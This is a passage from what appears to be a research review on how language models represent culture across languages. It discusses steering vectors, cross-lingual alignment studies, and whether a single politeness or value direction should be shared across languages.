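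They also subtracted the English version of a prompt from its translation to get a vector for the change of language. This vector raised the share of local answers for Russia from 53% to only 61%, compared with 79% for the vector for the stated country. Going by these results, the language of a prompt carries some cultural information, but much less than a short sentence about where the user lives.

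The most surprising result is in the fourth column of the table, where the average of the vectors for Bangladesh, France, Russia and the United States makes Turkish answers more likely, even though it can't contain much about Turkey. The averaged vector may push the model to answer for the user's own country, which the prompt's language indicates. If so, a component shared by all languages can produce answers that differ between cultures.

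Veselovsky and colleagues raise a simpler explanation: with only two options, the vector may just push the model away from the American answer. For the American questions, the averaged vector did work best when they subtracted it. They therefore repeated the test with five options, one from each country. Adding the average of the other four countries' vectors raised the share of American answers to American questions from 22% to 37%. A push away from America would have lowered it, so the averaged vector does seem to contain something like "answer for this user's country". Stating the country was still far more effective, raising the share to 85%.

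The vectors are also imprecise. With the vector for Turkey, a request for a local recipe produced a Syrian dip, and a request for a traditional dance produced the dabke, which comes from the Levant. The vector for Russia led to Ukrainian borscht, and the one for Bangladesh led to a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in India. These few examples suggest that the vectors point to a region more than to a country. For every country except Turkey, GPT-4o rated the steered texts as more faithful to the culture than texts from prompts that named the country. Nobody from these countries rated the texts, so it's unclear how much weight GPT-4o's ratings deserve.

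### Adding a language vector

If language and culture are linked inside a model, moving it towards Bulgarian might also give it better access to facts about Bulgaria. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a competition on cultural knowledge. The questions were in English, such as which sport men in Ireland like to watch most, and each had four possible answers from different countries.

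They computed a vector for each language from about a thousand sentences of a translated collection, subtracting the mean activation in all the other languages from the mean in that language. They added the vector for the country's language to the activations of Qwen2.5-72B. The system reached 87% accuracy and came seventh among 17 teams, but steering contributed little. It raised accuracy by at most 1.5 points for individual combinations of language and region and lowered it for others. Averaged over regions, the change was below half a point.

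There are two likely reasons. First, the questions already named the country, as in the explicit prompts of Veselovsky and colleagues, so a vector could add little. Second, the sentences were translations of one another, so the vectors mostly represent linguistic form. Mexico and Ecuador shared one Spanish vector, which therefore can't encode any difference between them. Al Ghussin and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors conflate language with culture.

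They also compared the vectors with random ones, whose effects stayed closer to zero. The comparison somewhat favours the random vectors, because each of their values averages four draws, which reduces the spread. But the language vectors clearly had no reliable benefit, whether or not their effect was larger than that of noise.

### Seventy-five countries in one language

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, held language fixed by using only English prompts. Their benchmark, CultureLens, has 9,261 everyday situations based on descriptions of social norms in 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the model has to say what the host should do. The documented norm for Indonesia is to put the present aside and open it later.

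Arif and colleagues compared the activation just before the answer with and without the sentence that names the country. In all three models, naming the United States moved the activation least, and naming another English-speaking country moved it less than naming most other countries. When no country is named, the models therefore already behave roughly as if they were answering for the United States. Country names that moved the activation further also tended to improve the answers for those countries more. The correlation was between 0.49 and 0.65, and between 0.40 and 0.59 when English-speaking countries were excluded.

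They also averaged the activations for each country and compared the distances between these averages with the distances between countries in the World Values Survey, which covers 43 of the 75. The correlations were:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.52 |

Script and grammar can't explain these correlations, because all the prompts were in English. This is the best evidence so far that activations contain information about differences between countries that is independent of linguistic form. But the information may not be about values. Each country has its own set of situations, so two countries whose norms mostly concern gifts and visits will have similar averages partly for that reason. Countries that are close in the survey are also often neighbours, and the model may represent them as similar because texts mention them together. Asking the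 same questions about every country would remove the first problem, and controlling for geographic distance would reduce the second.

The distances are only a correlation, and the interventions in the same study test a separate question, which is what happens to a model's cultural knowledge when the prompt contradicts it. When the prompt named Indonesia but claimed that people there open presents immediately, most answers followed the claim. Across the benchmark, the share of answers matching the documented norm fell from 58% to 18% in Llama and from 63% to 16% in Gemma.

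Arif and colleagues then prevented the later parts of the prompt and the answer from reading the false claim. On a sample of 400 situations, blocking it in every layer raised the share of correct answers from 18% to 58% in Llama and from 14% to 67% in Gemma. An improvement was expected, since this effectively removes the claim from the prompt. But blocking the claim in only four of Llama's 32 layers produced 73% of this effect, and blocking it in six of Gemma's 48 layers produced 86%. The models read a true statement about a norm at the same layers as a false one.

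A model can hold correct information about a country and still give an answer that ignores it. Finding cultural content with a probe, a distance or a cosine therefore doesn't show that the model uses it when it answers. Steering results are limited too, because a vector that makes a model answer as if the user had said "I live in Turkey" might reproduce a tendency to follow whatever the prompt claims, as well as anything the model has learned about Turkey.

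### Steering with the shared part and with the remainder

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, come closest to testing the shared and language-specific components of a concept direction separately. For each of four figures of speech (idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm), they computed the difference of means between figurative examples and plain image captions in up to six languages. They then asked four models to continue a plain caption, adding the vector while each model processed the prompt. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged whether the continuation contained the intended figure.

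Steering with a direction from another language raised the share of continuations that contained the intended figure of speech from 12.1% to 20.4%, averaged over 408 combinations of model, languages and figure. The share rose by 17.2 points for metaphor but only 1.0 for sarcasm. The direction introduces the type of expression, while the language of the prompt determines the wording. For example, a German metaphor direction made Qwen3-8B call a kitchen the "heart of the home" in English, and a Spanish idiom direction made Llama write that a boy "grinned from ear to ear".

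To separate the components, Liu and colleagues averaged the directions from all the other languages, giving $\bar v$, and scaled the average to length 1. From the target language's own direction $v$, also of length 1, they removed the part that lies along the average:

$$r = v - (v \cdot \bar v)\,\bar v$$

They then scaled $r$ to length 1 as well. Their remainder differs slightly from the language-specific component as defined for the English and Japanese example, because the average leaves out the target language and the remainder is always at right angles to it. The share of continuations with the intended figure in Qwen3-8B, averaged over the figures available, was:

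| Prompt language | No steering | Own direction | Average of other languages | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2% | 21.9% | 29.8% | 8.6% |
| Chinese | 14.7% | 28.0% | 28.7% | 24.2% |
| Bengali | 1.1% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Spanish | 5.4% | 12.9% | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Italian | 7.6% | 23.2% | 16.7% | 19.5% |
| German | 7.8% | 20.2% | 27.7% | 11.4% |

In English and Spanish, the remainder, which is the language-specific part, did nothing useful, and the average from the other languages worked better than the language's own direction. In Chinese and Italian, however, the remainder worked nearly as well as the full direction. Across all four models, the remainder was weaker than the language's own direction in all 24 combinations of model and language, but it still produced more of the intended figures than no steering in 52 of the 88 combinations of model, language and figure.

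Scaling the remainder to full length biases the test in its favor. If a language's own direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the average, the remainder is 0.44 times as long as the full direction, so steering with it at length 1 more than doubles its original strength.

Estimation error may explain part of the pattern. Each language's direction comes from at most 500 figurative examples, and the German directions for metaphor and irony come from only 200. Averaging over several languages reduces random error, so the average could be better than the German direction even if Germans use metaphor in their own way.

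The shared direction may also represent something other than figures of speech. The literal examples were image captions in every language, so part of what the directions share could be the difference between captions and other text. Liu and colleagues addressed this by replacing the captions with literal sentences from the figurative datasets, and steering still worked on average. But steering with the average of the directions for the *other* figures of speech also raised the rate of the intended figure, so the shared direction may partly be a general push towards more expressive writing.

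The study can't show whether the remainder contains cultural content, because the judge checked only whether a continuation contained a concept such as metaphor, not which metaphor it used. If the Chinese remainder made the model prefer metaphors that are common in China, those metaphors would have counted the same as any others. To find out, one could ask Chinese and Italian readers whether continuations steered with the remainder sound more natural or familiar than those steered with the average.

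### Value positions that move together

Countries can also differ in where they stand on the same dimension. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel use answers to the World Values Survey to place countries on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) tried to move models along each axis separately in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*.

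Dang and colleagues turned the survey's questions into 600 concrete two-option dilemmas in English. Instead of asking how important religion is, one dilemma asks whether an employee supports replacing religious holidays with elective ones. The model's score is the probability it gives the secular option, divided by the total probability of both options. Llama refused to answer direct questions 10% to 30% of the time, a problem this format avoids. To build a vector for an axis, they paired each situation with an option from each end of the axis and took the usual difference of means. The pairs name no country, so the vectors represent positions on an axis rather than any place's culture.

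Two annotators from India and Vietnam and a language model checked the 300 dilemmas in the test set, and 296 passed. The dilemmas only partly measure the survey's values. When 65 Vietnamese people answered both the survey and the dilemmas, their two sets of answers were significantly related for six of the ten topics.

Steering three models with three to four billion parameters along one axis also shifted their answers along the other. Dang and colleagues call this latent entanglement and report that it resembles the correlation between the two axes in the human survey data. It persisted when they steered with prompts instead of vectors, or with both.

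A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the vectors for secular values ($u$) and self-expression ($w$) both have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5. Adding $u$ to an activation then raises the projection score on $w$ by 0.5. Adding $u - 0.5\,w$ instead leaves the score on $w$ unchanged and raises the score on $u$ by 0.75. An experiment is needed to show whether a model's answers would follow these scores, since later layers may recombine the two directions.

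Entanglement could reflect a real pattern that the model has learned, since more secular countries also tend to put more weight on self-expression. It could also come from the dilemmas. Attitudes to abortion count towards the secular axis and attitudes to homosexuality towards the self-expression axis, and an option that favours individual freedom in family law probably counts towards both.

In either case, a single pair of vectors imposes the same link between the two axes on every country. This is a problem for countries that depart from the usual pattern, such as one that combines traditional views on religion with a strong emphasis on self-expression. Atari and colleagues found that the links between moral foundations differ between societies, so a model that reproduces the average link can misrepresent a society even if it places that society correctly on one axis.

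### Facts, values and style

Most of these results don't conflict, because they concern different properties. For a fact such as the colour of pumpkins in Japan, the answer itself differs between countries, so an average over other countries can't supply it. The average can at most prompt the model to look for a local answer. Whether a sentence is a metaphor hardly depends on the country, so it's unsurprising that a shared direction is enough to make the model produce one. Values are an intermediate case, because Danes and Vietnamese may differ in their positions on an axis that a single vector represents. The cultural difference would then be in the projection scores and not in the direction.

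The failure of the language vectors is also consistent with the success of the country vectors. Al Ghussin and colleagues added information about a language to prompts that already named a country, while Veselovsky and colleagues added information about a country to prompts that didn't name one. When Veselovsky and colleagues used a contrast between languages, it helped much less.

Culture neurons are harder to reconcile with the other findings. If the knowledge that distinguishes Iran from Germany sits in neurons that respond to Persian text, it's unclear why vectors from English prompts can make a model give culturally Russian or Turkish answers in any language. One possibility is that the pure neurons respond to Persian idioms, dialogue and verse, and that other neurons hold most of the knowledge about Iran. Existing models and methods would be enough to test this, since Namazifard and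 Galke used versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, as did Arif and colleagues. One could set the pure Persian neurons to zero and ask English questions about everyday life in Iran. If the answers got worse, but answers to English questions about France did not, it would mean that the neurons hold cultural content.

None of the six studies intervenes on the language-specific component of a politeness, offence or moral direction and compares the result with the judgments of local people. One could add the Hindi component of a disrespect direction while a model judges English sentences, and see whether its judgments move towards those of Indian raters who read the same sentences.

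## What is lost when one shared direction is forced on every language

A company that moderates comments in forty languages would find it convenient to use one politeness direction for all of them. The obvious candidate is the shared component, the average of the directions from the individual languages. Take the invented directions again, (4, 1) for English and (4, −1) for Japanese, and a text whose activation is (1, −5):

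| Direction | Calculation | Projection score |
|---|---|---|
| English (4, 1) | 4 × 1 + 1 × (−5) | −1 |
| Japanese (4, −1) | 4 × 1 + (−1) × (−5) | 9 |
| Average (4, 0) | 4 × 1 + 0 × (−5) | 4 |

With a threshold of 0, the text is impolite by the English direction and polite by the Japanese one. By the average it is polite in both languages, so the disagreement has disappeared. In general, the score on a language's own direction has two parts:

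$$v_c^l \cdot h = \bar v_c \cdot h + d_c^l \cdot h$$

Using only the shared component drops the language-specific part of the score. For this text, that part is −5 in English and +5 in Japanese, so it is larger in magnitude than the shared score of 4.

Whether this is a loss depends on what the vertical coordinate represents. Suppose it falls as a text becomes more apologetic, and the text is a refusal that apologises four times. If Japanese readers find it considerate and English readers find it insincere, the two original scores were accurate and the average fits neither group. But suppose the coordinate only reflects how a sentence ends, and the English direction has a 1 there because many of the polite English examples happened to end in a question mark. If readers in both countries find the text mildly polite, the English score of −1 was a mistake, and averaging corrects it.

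Averaging can also do damage when the difference is only in linguistic form. Suppose the casual *taberu* ("eat") is at (0, 2) and the respectful *tabemasu* is at (0, −2). The Japanese direction scores them −2 and 2, while the average direction scores both 0 and misses a difference that any Japanese speaker would notice. The verb-ending component is useless for English text, but a filter for Japanese text would miss this difference without it.

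Some cultural differences remain when every language shares one direction, because they come from the activations. One example is the opposite scores for asking a new colleague's age in Korean and English. Methods that change the activations can remove these differences too.

### Gains on universal questions, losses on cultural ones

Cross-lingual alignment means training or steering a model to represent a sentence and its translation alike, which developers often want so that facts the model learned from English text are available in Korean. Hämmerl and colleagues found that training on parallel sentences made moral scores more similar across languages, though it may have removed noise rather than cultural differences. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) measured the gains and losses from alignment separately.

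The percentage of the body that is water is the same everywhere, but the emergency number depends on the country. A model that learns to answer 911 in every language has lost these differences. Han and colleagues measured the gains with Global MMLU, a set of exam-style questions on academic and professional subjects, and the losses with BLEnD, which covers everyday life in many countries. They removed phrases like "in Greece" from the BLEnD questions, so the model had to infer the country from the language. All questions were multiple-choice.

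The model was Gemma 3 12B, and the languages were Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. Han and colleagues compared four alignment methods:

- Translated instructions: they translated 6,000 English instructions and answers into the six languages and trained the model on all versions.
- Middle-layer alignment: extra training pulls the activations of a sentence and its translation together at layer 24 and pushes those of unrelated sentences apart.
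- Cross-lingual optimisation: the model learns to prefer an answer in the language of the question over the same answer in another language.
- Steering towards English: without any training, they add the average difference between English questions and their translations to the activations at layer 20.

The table shows average accuracy over the six languages, with the change from the unaligned model in brackets.

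| | Universal questions | Cultural questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned model | 58.9% | 47.6% |
| Steering towards English | 59.1% (+0.3) | 47.0% (−0.6) |
| Translated instructions | 59.7% (+0.9) | 46.9% (−0.7) |
| Cross-lingual optimisation | 60.8% (+1.9) | 44.3% (−3.4) |
| Middle-layer alignment | 61.2% (+2.3) | 45.0% (−2.7) |

On average, every method gained on universal questions and lost on cultural ones, and the two with the largest gains also had the largest losses. The results varied widely between languages. Cross-lingual optimisation lowered Arabic scores by 7.2 points and Chinese scores by only 0.7.

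The losses seem to come partly from a drift towards answers from English-speaking countries. About 40% of the BLEnD questions included the American or British answer as an option. As each kind of training went on, the model chose this option more often for questions in other languages.

Han and colleagues then tried to restore the local answers by adding a vector for the stated country, computed using Veselovsky and colleagues' method. Adding this vector helped most at layer 28, while steering towards English worked best at layer 20. At layer 28 the country and English vectors were nearly at right angles, so adding one barely affected the other. They were closer to parallel in shallower layers.

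With both vectors added, the unaligned model reached 59.4% on universal questions and 55.4% on cultural ones. The model aligned with cross-lingual optimisation reached 61.0% and 50.9%. Steering made the aligned model more accurate on cultural questions than the unaligned model had been without steering, but the gap between the two models on those questions grew from 3.4 to 4.5 points. Han and colleagues conclude that alignment mostly suppresses cultural knowledge, but that some of it is irretrievably lost.

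There is little evidence that the loss is irretrievable. The layers were chosen by testing only the model trained on translated instructions, so another layer might have worked better for the other models. A stronger test would name the country in the question. If the aligned model still did worse than the unaligned one on questions that name Greece, it would probably have lost the knowledge itself.

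The study also covers only one model and tests facts and customs, not judgments of politeness or morality. A point of accuracy on an exam is hard to weigh against a point on everyday customs. Each language stands for one country, and the Arabic questions were all about Algeria, so an answer that fits Egypt could count as wrong. Before any alignment, accuracy was lowest in Arabic (38.9%) and Spanish (39.9%), which are official languages in many countries, and between 47.8% and 58.6% in the other four languages. Some answers counted here as poor localisation may be reasonable guesses about the wrong country.

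### A later evaluation with smaller losses

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, found much less damage. They tested four kinds of method on three models with four to eight billion parameters. The most reliable method trains a model to rank the possible answers to a question in the same order in every language. It raised a measure of consistency between languages by 6 to 20 points in every combination of model and dataset.

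Most of that gain was limited to tasks similar to the training task. When Qi and colleagues trained models on factual statements and tested them on multiple-choice exams, consistency hardly changed. This limited transfer may also be why the models mostly kept their cultural answers.

The researchers checked the cultural answers in two ways. First, they used GeoMLAMA, a set of questions whose answers can depend on the place, and looked separately at those where the right answer differs between two languages. In Qwen2.5, after the training that had raised consistency most, the largest drop on these questions was 1.5 points, for Chinese. Second, they removed the countries from BLEnD questions and had the models answer in their own words. In seven of nine combinations of model and training data, accuracy in languages other than English changed by less than a point. The largest drop was 4.28 points,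 for Gemma 3.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the gap. Qi and colleagues trained on questions with the same answer everywhere, while Han and colleagues trained on general instructions, which may affect more of what a model does. GeoMLAMA also has only 125 test questions, so a loss of 3.4 points is about four questions. Han and colleagues used about 20,000 cultural questions per language.

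Qi and colleagues suggest that the models already represent the two kinds of question differently, so training on one kind barely affects the other. A linear classifier could separate the two kinds using the models' activations, but it could also do so using simple word vectors. They acknowledge that the separation may therefore come from topic and wording.

### The argument for uniformity

Suppose a user tells a model that they are British and asks who the most famous writer is. The model answers Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) calls this a failure to follow instructions. The user is the same person in both languages, so the choice of language adds no information the model needs.

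The proposed remedy, C-3PO, uses a vote across languages. The model answers an everyday question in eight languages, and the most common answer becomes the target if the model gave it in at least two languages and no other answer was equally common. In the languages where the model answered differently, training then makes it prefer the target over its original answer.

The first row below shows how well answers agreed across languages when the prompt stated no nationality, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The second row shows how often answers matched the country when the prompt stated one, and the third shows accuracy on BLEnD for the eight countries covered by the training.

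| Before and after training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between languages | 0.309 → 0.405 | 0.409 → 0.484 | 0.581 → 0.658 |
| Match with the stated country | 42.4% → 43.2% | 49.9% → 43.1% | 58.4% → 55.9% |
| Cultural knowledge | 62.7% → 62.4% | 69.8% → 62.0% | 72.7% → 71.1% |

Agreement between languages rose in all three models, but Llama got worse at following the stated nationality and lost 7.8 points on cultural knowledge. A variant with a softer vote recovered most of this. A model can be consistent across languages and still wrong about the user, for instance by giving a Mexican user the American answer in eight languages.

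The training also affects cases that the argument for it does not cover. Resck and colleagues drew the consensus from questions that mention no country, and consistency rose even for prompts with no stated nationality. They say that adapting to the prompt's language is often appropriate in such cases. They recommend this training only where a stated identity defines the expected culture, and warn that someone could use it to impose one culture's answers on every language.

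When a question specifies the country, the right answer can't depend on the language. For *MMA-ASIA*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) had local experts write questions about eight Asian countries and then translated them into English. GPT-4o answered 71.4% of the text questions about Korea correctly in Korean and 68.8% in English. Accuracy was often higher in English than in local languages with little training text, but Chinese and Japanese matched or beat English. Forcing every language to agree with English would therefore have removed some correct answers, such as the name of a Uyghur ancestral lineage that has no standard English form.

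Basic rights are another argument for uniformity. If one group of raters objects less than another to a violation of someone's rights, developers may have good reason not to reproduce that leniency. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) uses the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a common yardstick for dilemmas in several languages. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, treats human rights and human safety as red lines. But a list of rights doesn't settle every case, because rights can conflict with one another or with public safety. The models in the multilingual study accepted limits more readily during natural disasters than during civil unrest, and more readily for economic, social and cultural rights than for civil and political ones.

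Inferring a culture from a language also risks stereotyping. Someone who writes in Arabic may be a Christian in Beirut or a student in Berlin. The labelling rules in *The Culture Funnel* (2026) forbid marking a location just because a prompt isn't in English, so "Hola, cómo estás?" counts as coming from an unknown place. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) likewise instructs the model not to infer cultural identities from names or language when generating cultural background.

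### Medical questions

The case for uniformity may seem strongest in medicine, because a drug works the same way whatever language the patient speaks. Most multilingual medical benchmarks rest on this assumption. Bui and colleagues describe two that translate a Spanish licensing exam into other languages and keep the Spanish physicians' answers as the key. They also cite a study in which GPT-4o and Qwen3 gave more stigmatising answers about mental health in Chinese than in English and underestimated how severe a depression was. That difference would be hard to defend as respect for Chinese culture.

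Other differences are easier to defend. When researchers tested a chatbot that advises Indian women on sexual and reproductive health, a benchmark marked down its dietary advice because it didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States. The benchmark also rejected breastfeeding advice that left out American federal law.

To find out what professionals think, Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States. Respondents chose between two positions: that the language of a question should not influence the answer, or that answers should reflect the medical approaches prevailing in the culture of the language used. The share who wanted the same answer in every language was:

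| Anthropologists | Medical professionals | Language-technology researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 19.2% | 53.7% | 61.2% |

Medical professionals in Germany were the only medical or technical group whose preference differed significantly from an even split, with 65% favouring consistency. In the United States, 57% of medical professionals favoured adaptation. Bui and colleagues also asked 11 language models to answer as members of these professions, and their answers exaggerated the support for consistency, at 83.6% for medical personas and 80.0% for technical ones.

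The survey question ties culture to language, so a doctor who thinks answers should depend on the patient's country, not language, had no good option except to write in a different answer. A survey of professionals also doesn't show which policy helps patients. Bui and colleagues found no study that measured this, and no benchmark that separates questions with one correct answer from questions whose answer varies by place.

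### The argument for variation

The main argument for variation is that people disagree. If Singaporeans and South Africans label the same posts differently, a single direction has to misrepresent at least one group. Averaging doesn't make the result neutral either, because the average follows whichever language supplies most of the data. Suppose 95% of the texts behind a pooled direction are English and 5% are Japanese. In the example, the pooled direction is

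$$0.95 \times (4, 1) + 0.05 \times (4, -1) = (4,\ 0.9)$$

and the text at (1, −5) scores 4 − 4.5 = −0.5. It is now impolite in both languages, as the English direction had it. Giving each language equal weight helps only if the set of languages is balanced. With nine languages whose directions match the English one, plus Japanese, the average is (4, 0.8) and the text scores exactly 0.

Voting among languages has a similar weakness. In Resck and colleagues' study, the share of American answers was up to 4.1 percentage points higher among the consensus answers chosen for training than among the model's original answers. The trained models did not show this shift, and no country's share of their answers moved by more than 1.2 points. The majority can also be wrong. Qi and colleagues tested another method that learns from agreement between languages, using questions with a correct answer. The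 answer it selected was correct only 39% to 60% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) makes the broader objection that much work on aligning AI with human values treats those values as a single dimension, although people disagree about them deeply and persistently. A shared concept direction does this literally, since it places every judgment of politeness on one line.

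### Which differences are legitimate

Neither argument settles which particular differences a model should keep. Research on pluralistic alignment, which aims to make models serve people with different values, offers some help. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three ways in which a model can handle disagreement. Applied to a question in Japanese about whether to leave a tip, they would look like this:

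| Approach | What the model does | Answer about the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Gives the whole range of reasonable answers | Customers tip in the United States but not in Japan |
| Steerable pluralism | Answers from a perspective that someone has chosen | No, if the user says they are in Japan |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a target population does | Mostly no, if the target is people in Japan |

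*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places cultural alignment and personalisation under steerable pluralism. But if a model switches politeness directions whenever the language changes, it expresses a perspective that nobody chose.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also asks whose judgments define success, which may be those of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. A language is none of these, so a developer who keeps the Spanish component of an offensiveness direction should be able to name the people whose judgments it represents and check it against their ratings. If no group of raters shares the difference it encodes, that difference is an error. People within a country also disagree, so even a confirmed difference describes only the group's average.

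A legitimate difference should also depend on the user's circumstances, not on the language itself. The emergency number varies by location, and a Greek tourist in New York who asks for it in Greek needs 911. Language is only evidence of where the user is, and weak evidence for Spanish or Arabic. Once the user has stated their location, the language of the question should not affect which number the model gives.

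Whether a message is polite often depends on the recipient's circumstances rather than the user's. A Japanese manager who asks a model to check an email to a British client wants to know how the client will read it, which the model cannot tell from the language of the request or the manager's nationality.

A question's wording doesn't always show whether its answer depends on culture. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) uses a language model to separate questions that presuppose a particular country or identity from those that don't. "As a Japanese citizen, how do you view..." goes only to Japanese annotators, while questions without such a presupposition go to annotators in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. However, some of these questions still have different answers in the four countries, as the one about the emergency number does.

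Pluralism also has limits. The *Roadmap* restricts the range to "reasonable" answers, and *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) excludes perspectives that violate safety requirements, rights or professional duties. Under OpenAI's *Our approach to localization*, adapting a model to a country may change its language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. These limits are clearest for facts. But countries disagree about whether a joke about a king is reasonable, so somebody has to decide whose limit applies.

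### Alternatives to a single direction

The two extremes are one direction for all languages and one direction per language. Using a direction per language keeps whatever the languages disagree about, including the errors. For languages with little training text, errors can dominate. The Yoruba sentiment directions were barely reproducible, for example, so a filter built on one of them would partly follow chance. A simple compromise keeps only a fraction $w$ of each language-specific component:

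$$\tilde v_c^l = \bar v_c + w\, d_c^l, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1$$

With $w = 0.5$, the English and Japanese directions become (4, 0.5) and (4, −0.5), and the text at (1, −5) scores 1.5 and 6.5. Researchers could set $w$ near 1 where a language's direction is reproducible and near 0 where it isn't. This reduces random error, but it can't separate cultural content from linguistic form, and it still applies the same direction to every speaker of a language.

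Another option keeps the shared direction and adjusts the score by an offset $b_g$ for a stated community $g$, such as the users of a Singaporean forum:

$$s_g(h) = \bar v_c \cdot h + b_g$$

Adding an offset has the same effect as lowering the threshold for that community. It works for differences in severity, such as those in ratings of offence, but it can't represent a disagreement that depends on the text. In the example, an offset of −5 for English readers gives the text at (1, −5) its English score of −1. But the same offset also gives −1 to a text at (1, 5), whose English score is 9.

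For such cases, the score needs a further term:

$$s_g(h) = (\bar v_c + u_g) \cdot h + b_g$$

Here $u_g$ is a correction to the direction for community $g$. Researchers could estimate it from several communities' labels for the same texts, such as the CREHate posts.

*Labels have Human Values* (2026) describes a related approach for tasks on which people disagree. The approach predicts labels separately for groups of people who share values and adjusts the predicted probabilities to be reliable within each group. Grouping by values avoids treating everyone in a country as the same. The system would learn the user's perspective from a written explanation, a list of values or, where ethical, a description of their background.

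| Option | Differences it can represent | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | Those already present in the activations | Follows the languages with the most data |
| One direction per language | Any difference between languages | Keeps errors and treats a language as a culture |
| Shared direction with an offset for a stated community | Differences in severity | Misses disagreements about particular texts |
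| Shared direction with an offset and a correction | Severity and particular texts | Needs many labels from every community |
| Asking the user | Individual differences, as far as the user can describe them | Interrupts the user and is impossible for a filter |

A method that relies on stated context works only if the model uses that context. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) tests this with conversations that contain no clue to the user's country, hints such as the French shop Fnac, or the sentence "I am from [country]". For example, a French user should get a temperature as 40 °C and an American as 104 °F. As the title indicates, a model can work out where someone is from and still not use that in its answer.

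Asking users their nationality avoids guessing, but few people would want to state it before every request. A content filter can't ask the writer of each comment, so the forum's operator would have to choose which community's standard applies.

An assistant could score a text on the directions of several communities and ask who will read it only when the directions disagree. With a threshold of 0, a text at (2, 1) is polite by both the English and the Japanese direction, so the assistant doesn't need to ask. A text at (1, −5) scores −1 and 9 on the two directions, so the assistant should ask. If the directions differ only in linguistic form, however, the question will be pointless.
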